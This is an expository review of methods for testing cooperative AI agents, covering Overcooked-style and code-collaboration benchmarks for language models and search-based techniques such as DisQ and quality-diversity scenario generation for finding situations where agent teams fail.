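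A question takes less computation than a test in the game, and the tester can repeat exactly the same situation with any model. The three questions can also help explain a failure, which a pass rate alone can't do. If a model answers correctly that the pot needs two more onions and that Bob wants one, but sends Alice on the long walk anyway, the fault is in its planning. Agashe and colleagues report accuracy separately for each type of question, so to measure how often this happens, a researcher would have to look at the three answers for each situation together.

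Listing the options can make a question easier than the corresponding test. A cook that always goes to the dispenser would fail the state test where the onion it needs is on a nearby counter. A model with the same habit might choose the counter if "pick up onion from the counter" is among the answers. Asking for the next action without listing options would avoid this, but someone would then have to judge the replies.

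A right answer also doesn't show that the agent can act on it. In Knott and colleagues' tests, the network chose every step, so an agent that headed for the right place but got stuck on a corner would fail. When a language model plays, a path-finding program moves the cook. If the cook blocks a corridor, the fault may be in that program, so a test in the game evaluates the whole system and not just the model.

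The kitchen also doesn't change while a model thinks about a question. At the speed people played in the CooT study, 15 steps would pass while a model took three seconds to decide, and Bob might have fetched an onion himself by then. Agashe and colleagues describe their language-model agents as too slow for real-time play, and in Overcooked they left out the extra step of reasoning about the partner because it took too long and cost too much.

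The largest difference concerns memory. A trained cook has to detect for itself that its partner has stopped moving, but a language model receives only what the tester writes down. If the tester writes "Bob has not moved for 30 steps", the model no longer has to detect this. Listing Bob's position at each step would be a fairer test, because the model would still have to spot the pattern.

With such a list, a tester could also easily build the paired test described earlier by writing two prompts that end in the same state and differ only in Bob's recorded moves.

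### Cooks who have to ask for help

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went back to whole games in *Collab-Overcooked*, but designed them so that neither cook could work alone. The two language-model agents have separate halves of the kitchen, with different equipment, and pass things across a shared counter. Only one agent has the recipe, so it has to tell the other what to do.

There are 30 dishes in six levels of difficulty. A level-1 dish takes at least 2 actions that the cooks have to coordinate, and a level-6 dish takes 17. The pair must finish within 1.5 times the shortest possible time. The table shows success rates for two of the strongest models. Each rate is based on ten attempts at each of the five dishes in a level.

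| Level | Coordinated actions needed | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 5 | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 7 | 68% | 56% |
| 4 | 9 | 34% | 22% |
| 5 | 12 | 2% | 4% |
| 6 | 17 | 4% | 6% |

Ten human volunteers, working in pairs with the same information, were nearly perfect at every level. In the version published in November 2025, Sun and colleagues tested 13 models instead of 10 and still found weaknesses in starting a collaboration and adapting as it went on.

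GPT-4o's success rate drops more on longer recipes than the number of actions alone can explain. Its results on the first two levels are consistent with each coordinated action succeeding 97% of the time. At that rate, it would complete 60% of level-6 dishes, since $0.97^{17}\approx0.60$, but it completed 4%. Longer recipes may also be harder because they require keeping track of progress.

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause with an experiment close to a set of unit tests. They took 25 moments from recorded games at level 3, five for each of the five actions the helper must perform in order. They gave a model each moment 20 times, with the same description and memory of the game, and recorded whether it made a useful request. They also tested whether the model responded usefully when it was the helper.

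To decide what counts as useful, they compare the helper's actions with a reference sequence written by hand. Let $m$ be the length of that sequence, $n$ the number of actions taken so far, and $D$ the number of reference steps completed in order, without skipping any. The score is

$$S=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D}{m+\beta^2 n},\qquad \beta=0.95$$

A request or response passes if it would raise $S$. Suppose the reference sequence has five steps and the helper has fetched some tofu, put it on the chopping board and cut it. The helper's score is then 0.74. Picking up the chopped tofu would raise the score to 0.88, so a request to do so passes. Picking up an egg would lower it to 0.66, because $n$ goes up while $D$ stays the same.

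All four models did well on the first of the five actions and worse on later ones. They tended to request a step too early or to repeat one that the helper had already completed. Rewriting the recipe with one action per line raised the scores but did not stop the decline. When the researchers moved the needed action to the top of the recipe, the decline largely disappeared. They conclude that the models are biased towards the beginning of a sequence and fail to track their position in a long one.

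The last experiment may make the task too easy. One of the reordered recipes lists putting a pepper on the chopping board first and picking it up only at step 5. A model that always requests the first line of the recipe would do well with every reordered version, but with the original recipe it would succeed only at the first action. The results therefore support the idea that models favour the first line, but they don't show that a model can work out which step comes next.

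These 25 moments do isolate single situations, and they show why a pair fails, which the success rates can't. But they cover only cooperative exchanges between two agents following one recipe. None includes a partner who ignores a request or puts the wrong thing on the counter.

### Programmers who share a codebase

Language-model agents are more likely to work together on software than on cooking tasks. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each must add a different feature. They work on separate copies and cannot see each other's changes, but they can message each other at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

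The researchers checked that the features were compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict, for example because both edit the same lines, so the agents have to agree on who changes what.

As a control, a single agent had to add both features. Two agents based on GPT-5, or two based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as the single agent. These models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current agents. The comparison is still useful because it separates failures to cooperate from failures to write the code.

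For most models, messages reduced the number of conflicting edits. Conflicts occurred in 29% of tasks when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% otherwise. But the agents completed about as many tasks without messages as with them. They might, for instance, agree on which lines each would edit but never discuss which values their code should use.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If every pair of agents had the same independent chance of a clash, the rate would have fallen further, to 32% with three agents (three pairs) and 10% with four (six pairs).

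Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do something it had promised. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

CooperBench scores complete tasks, so it doesn't isolate any of these situations. A designer could turn the most common one into a unit test by replacing the partner with a script that sends a fixed message saying it will add a certain variable at a certain place. The agent would pass if its own changes worked with that variable after the merge. This would be a partner-memory test, because the right code depends on what the partner said earlier, and the message would be the only evidence.

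### One model with two cooks

*DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, tests current models and adds images. It has 20 kitchens built in a 3D game engine. Some have moving counters or floors, and some require the cooks to pass items between separate areas. The model sees the kitchen from above and gives each cook an action and a target square. It has to find the pots and dispensers in the image because the text doesn't give their locations. The engine moves the cooks to their targets and pauses the game until the model responds.

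Each kitchen has four orders, so there are 80 in total. The researchers ran every model once per kitchen, along with a simple script that has the exact location of every station. A command counts as valid if the action is possible and the target is on or next to the correct station.

| Controller | Orders completed, out of 80 | Kitchens with at least one delivery, out of 20 | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|---|
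| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 18 | 84.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 | 16 | 75.6% |
| Script | 17 | 14 | not applicable |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 8 | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 5 | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 6 | 49.7% |

Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed only 35% of orders. GPT-4-turbo had been given the distance to every station in writing and had no order deadlines, so this result doesn't show that models have become worse at the task since then. Claude Opus 5 gave a higher share of valid commands than Qwen3.8-27B but completed fewer orders, so choosing valid commands is not enough to do well. With one run per kitchen, small gaps between models mean little. All the models were set to a low level of reasoning.

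The benchmark does not test how an agent responds to a partner, because the same model controls both cooks. The setup resembles self-play, but the model also has the advantage of reading what one cook is doing and where it is heading when it chooses an action for the other. Jiao and colleagues say that they evaluate coordination between two players controlled by one model, not inferences about an independent partner.

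It also doesn't isolate single situations, since each result comes from a whole game of 4,000 simulation steps. But every game has a fixed starting state, and the model already makes a separate decision for each cook. A designer could therefore script one cook to stand still or hold on to a chopping board, and let the model control the other. To test whether the model takes over an absent partner's work, the designer would have to leave out the three kitchens with separate areas, where one cook can't finish a dish alone.

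## Searching for failing situations automatically

To find faults that nobody thought to test for, a program can try thousands of starting states and keep those from which the agents do badly. Software engineers call this search-based testing. *Gimitest* (2026) describes a tool for testing trained policies that is meant to find inputs, such as starting states, from which the agent fails at its task.

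### How a search works

The program chooses a starting state, runs the agents from it, scores the outcome, and changes the state to try to make the outcome worse. It repeats this until it reaches its limit on the number of games.

A genetic algorithm does this with a group of states at once. It represents each state as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of both cooks and of three plates. After running a game from every state, it picks the two lowest-scoring states as "parents". It builds new lists by taking each number from one parent or the other at random, then changes a few numbers slightly. If a plate blocks the way in one parent and a cook starts in a dead end in the other, some of the new states will have both problems.

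Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested single agents this way on two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill. They also trained a model to predict which episodes would contain faults and used it to guide the search. Their search found significantly more faults than random testing did.

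### A low score instead of a wrong action

Nobody can write a success criterion for each of thousands of states, so a search needs one definition of failure that works for all of them. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) compare search methods by counting a game as a failure if its total reward is at or below the 5th percentile for games from random starting states. This definition works in any game with a score and doesn't require anyone to decide what the agents should have done.

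A hand-built test specifies an action that the tested agent must take, so a failure is clearly that agent's. A shared reward doesn't show which agent was at fault. If one cook blocks a corridor and the pair deliver nothing, both cooks get zero, whichever of them should have moved. A low score may not even reflect a mistake, because the best possible pair would also score poorly in a kitchen where the onions are far from the pot. The threshold for failure is also relative, so the worst 5% of a pair's games count as failures even if the pair always scores between 190 and 200 points.

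Comparing the agents with a better policy solves part of this problem. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) searches simulated football matches for situations with high *regret*, the gap in performance between the tested policy and the best possible one. It uses a reference policy in place of the best possible one. If a situation is equally hard for both policies, the regret is zero. High regret shows that the team could have done better, but it still doesn't show which player made the mistake.

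A search can also use a measure other than reward. *FairTest* (2026), for example, looks for episodes in which a multi-agent system scores poorly on a fairness index.

### DisQ: looking for agents that disagree

Running a game from every candidate state takes time. Gross and colleagues' method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), skips most of these games. It applies to agents trained by Q-learning. Each agent's network estimates, for every possible action, the total reward the agent would receive if it took that action and then acted as well as it could. These estimates are called Q-values. Agents that share a reward should have roughly the same estimated total, so a large difference suggests that at least one estimate is wrong.

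The method has four steps:

1. Generate a starting state, either at random or with a genetic algorithm.
2. Show each agent $i$ its view of the state $s$ and record its highest Q-value, $Q_i^{\max}(s)$.
3. Add up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\left|Q_i^{\max}(s)-Q_j^{\max}(s)\right|$$

4. Run the game only if $D(s)$ is above a threshold $\lambda$.

In Gross and colleagues' example, one agent expects a total of 100 after its best action and the other expects only 20, so $D(s)=80$. If $\lambda$ were 30, DisQ would run this game. A third agent expecting 60 would raise the sum to $80+40+40=160$. Larger teams tend to have larger sums, so each team needs its own threshold.

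The researchers set the threshold at the 90th percentile of $D(s)$ measured in 25 starting states, so that DisQ should select about one state in ten. With so few measurements, this share is only approximate. When they simulated the calibration many times, it averaged 12.8% and usually fell between 4% and 25%.

DisQ can also guide a genetic search. States below the threshold get the worst possible rating, which keeps them from becoming parents.

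### What DisQ found

Gross and colleagues used four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent can send messages but not move, and the other must find the right landmark. In Coin Collector, agents gather coins on a grid, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. The researchers trained each team in two ways, centralised (one network for all the agents) and decentralised (a separate network for each). They then ran each testing method 25 times, with a budget of 1,000 episodes per run. Episodes that DisQ skipped still counted towards the budget.

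The table shows the results for the decentralised team in Speaker Listener.

| Testing method | Games run | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random states with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

Genetic search with DisQ found almost as many failures as random testing in less than a fifth as many games. DisQ accounts for only part of this improvement. Random testing's failure rate is 5% by definition, and genetic search and DisQ each roughly doubled it on their own. Genetic search without DisQ found the most failures, so DisQ is most useful when running a game takes a lot of time or compute. The failures may be near-copies of one another, because each generation descends from only two parents. Gross and colleagues say they can't assess how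 varied the failures are.

DisQ helped in most environments but not all. In centralised Simple Spread with three agents, 20.7% of the games run by genetic search were failures without DisQ, but only 5.9% with it. In Knight Wizard Zombies, no method made a practical difference. The agents' starting positions accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in reward there, compared with 7.0% in Simple Spread with two agents, so changing them could have little effect.

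The results in centralised Coin Collector show again how an average can hide failures. The failure rate rose from 8.6% with random testing to between 13% and 25% with the other three methods. (The random rate was above 5% because many games tied at the threshold.) The average reward also rose, by 10% to 29%, which on its own would suggest that these methods had found easier starting states. The selected games were more extreme in both directions. As a made-up example, suppose nine random games in ten score 22 points and the other scores 10, for a mean of 20.8. If seven selected games in ten score 35 and three score 10, the mean is 27.5, although failures are three times as common.

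Gross and colleagues suspect the genetic algorithm, because the same thing happened when they used it without DisQ. But the algorithm can't be the whole explanation, because DisQ had the same effect on randomly generated states.

### Whether low reward means failed cooperation

Gross and colleagues claim only that DisQ finds games with low rewards, because a single agent acting badly can also lower the team's reward. They counted visible mistakes in 25,000 random games per team to see how closely low reward matches failed coordination.

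| Team | Mistake | Failed games with the mistake | Other games with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, centralised | Agents collide | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Simple Spread, decentralised | Agents collide | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| Speaker Listener, centralised | Listener ends nearest a wrong landmark | 98.6% | 64.5% |
| Speaker Listener, decentralised | Listener ends nearest a wrong landmark | 99.2% | 64.4% |

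The mistakes were 1.4 to 2.2 times as common in failed games, so low reward is related to poor coordination, but only loosely. In Simple Spread, most failed games had no collision. Only 5% of all games count as failures, so about 90% of the decentralised team's games with a collision were not failures.

The Speaker Listener agents may never have learned to communicate. Over all games, the listener ended nearest a wrong landmark about 66% of the time. The standard version of this game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored every message would do so about 67% of the time. If the agents never learned to communicate, the 1,008 failures are mostly starting states in which going to the wrong place carries an especially large penalty, and we can learn little from them about when a working partnership breaks down.

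It is also unclear how much the disagreement explains. In one failed game that Gross and colleagues examine, two centralised agents expected a total of about −40 but scored −83. Their estimates differed by 4.5, just over the threshold of 3.79. Both agents had overestimated the score by roughly 40 points, about ten times the difference between their estimates. The disagreement may have been a sign that the state was unfamiliar to both agents, not that their plans were incompatible.

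DisQ checks only the starting state, so it misses disagreements that develop later. In decentralised Simple Spread with two agents, the disagreement was above the threshold at the start in 22.3% of failures, crossed it only during the game in another 59.5%, and never crossed it in the rest. DisQ also depends on well-trained estimates. With some partly trained centralised teams, it selected fewer failures than random testing.

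The method would be hard to use for Knott and colleagues' tests because it needs a separate, comparable estimate of future reward from every agent. People and scripted partners don't provide one, and Knott and colleagues' trained agents output action probabilities rather than Q-values.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Searching is difficult when failures are so rare that almost every state gets the same score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After its full training of only 300,000 episodes, one agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A search program would need a huge number of episodes to learn what those few falls had in common.

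The researchers instead used failures from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting state and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew a batch of ordinary starting states, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Across five humanoid agents, finding a fall took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In simulated driving, finding a crash took a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

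Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use. They tested risky states more often than they would normally occur, then corrected for this by weighting. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of starting state $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and let $C_t$ be 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

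Suppose 0.5% of ordinary kitchens are cluttered, but a tester makes half of 200 test kitchens cluttered. Each failure in a cluttered kitchen has a weight of $0.005/0.5=0.01$. If the agent fails in 80 of the 100 cluttered kitchens and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is $80\times0.01/200=0.4\%$, whereas the unweighted rate is 40%. With the humanoid, this method took 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing took about 510,000.

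A search can estimate how often failures occur only if the tester knows how often each starting state comes up in use, which nobody knows in advance for games with people. Gross and colleagues do not weight starting states by frequency, so DisQ's 22.7% does not measure how often ordinary games fail.

The predictor also works only if weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Later tools have the same problem. INDAGO, by Biagiola and Tonella, learns from the training log which configurations lead to failure and starts its search from failures recorded there. *DreamTest* (2026) points out that the agent may since have learned to handle those configurations, and that a search starting from known failures may find the same ones again. It therefore reruns each configuration with the final agent and counts only new failures.

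### Searching for difficult partners and kitchens

A search can vary the partner as well as the starting state, but it must limit what the partner can do, because an unrestricted partner can make any agent fail. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) searches for failures across a range of partners, from accurate to erratic, instead of looking for the single worst failure.

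In their task, a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of several bottles, while the robot guesses which bottle the person wants and helps. The researchers varied the bottles' positions and a simulated person's steering errors. Their search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid with the distance between bottles on one axis and the size of the steering errors on the other. Each cell stores the scenario that produced the slowest run so far. The algorithm picks a stored scenario at random, alters it slightly, and saves the new one if its cell is empty or its run is slower than the stored one. With two bottles, 10,000 scenarios filled 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for an algorithm that searched only for slow runs.

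The grid shows how much steering error the robot can tolerate at each distance. It also revealed an unexpected failure. When one bottle was directly behind the other, the robot stopped at the nearer bottle even if the simulated person steered almost perfectly towards the further one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a cost formula that made the robot overconfident near a bottle, and removing part of the formula fixed the problem. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm. They also found that a person could free the robot by pushing the joystick as hard as possible, but would have to fight the robot.

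*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to Overcooked. A network trained on kitchens designed by people generated new layouts, and a second program made the smallest changes needed to make them playable. In one experiment, the researchers searched for layouts where a robot that had to infer its partner's next job did much worse than one that was told what the job was. Comparing the two robots cancels out difficulties they share, such as distant pots, much as regret does.

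Two of the failures they describe show why somebody has to watch the games. In one, the simulated human picked up an onion just as the robot filled the only available pot. With nowhere to put the onion, the human went to the pot and waited, blocking the robot, because of a fault in the program that played the human.

In the other game, the two cooks got stuck in a narrow corridor, which triggered a rule that made them move at random. The human happened to step towards the onion dispenser, so the robot inferred that the human wanted an onion and stayed where it was, although the human needed to get past to fetch a dish. The fault here was in the robot's inference, but the search had scored both games only as poor team performance.

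A study with 27 people tested 12 of the generated kitchens. The differences seen in simulation in how the cooks divided the ingredients and deliveries, and in how much they worked at the same time, also appeared with real people. Differences in the time spent stuck did not, because people quickly gave way to the robot. A search with a simulated partner can therefore find standoffs that would hardly affect the score of a team with a person in it, although the person would always have to be the one to move.

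Later work has made such searches need less computation and extended them to other robots. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) trained models to predict what the human and the robot would do, so fewer scenarios had to be simulated in full. It too reproduced failures in real interactions. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) brings this line of work together in a general framework.

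Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, vary object positions, lighting and camera angles to find settings in which a single robot often fails to follow an instruction. They then train the robot on its own successful runs in those settings. They run each setting four times and give a setting no credit if all four runs fail, because they need at least one success to learn from. This rule would work poorly for finding unit tests, because if an agent fails from some state 90% of the time, all four runs will fail with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%, and the search will usually discard one of the clearest faults it could find.

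### Turning a found failure into a test

Before writing a test, the designer should rerun the final agent many times from the state the search found, because a search that runs each state once will also find some states where the agent failed by chance. For example, if an agent fails 1% of the time whatever the starting state, 10,000 single runs will produce about 100 failures that have nothing to do with the state.

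The designer then has to find out whether the situation can be solved and who was at fault. Replacing one cook at a time with a capable program, such as Knott and colleagues' planning agent, can help with both. The corridor failure is a fair test of the robot, because a robot that backed out would let the human through. In the other failure, even a better robot might be unable to reach the pot because the human would be standing in front of it, so the designer should fix the simulated human rather than the robot.

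Next, the designer can simplify the game by starting it just before the mistake and removing loose objects one at a time for as long as the agent still fails. The objects that remain probably contribute to the failure. If the agent has a recurrent network, the test must also replay the earlier moves, so that the agent doesn't start with a blank memory.

A person then writes the success criterion, which might be that the robot leaves the corridor within ten time steps. If it is obvious from the kitchen that the partner needs a dish, this is a partner test. If only the partner's earlier attempts to get past show where it wants to go, it is a partner-memory test. The script should then have the partner push forward several times before it takes the misleading step back. Other people should try the situation without knowing the criterion, to check that they would also back out.

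Finally, the designer makes several versions of the failing situation, such as one with the corridor mirrored or one with the cooks a square further along, and runs them on agents trained with other seeds. If only the original agent fails, and only in the original kitchen, the search has probably found a quirk of one network. If other agents fail too, the fault probably comes from the training method, and the test belongs in the suite.
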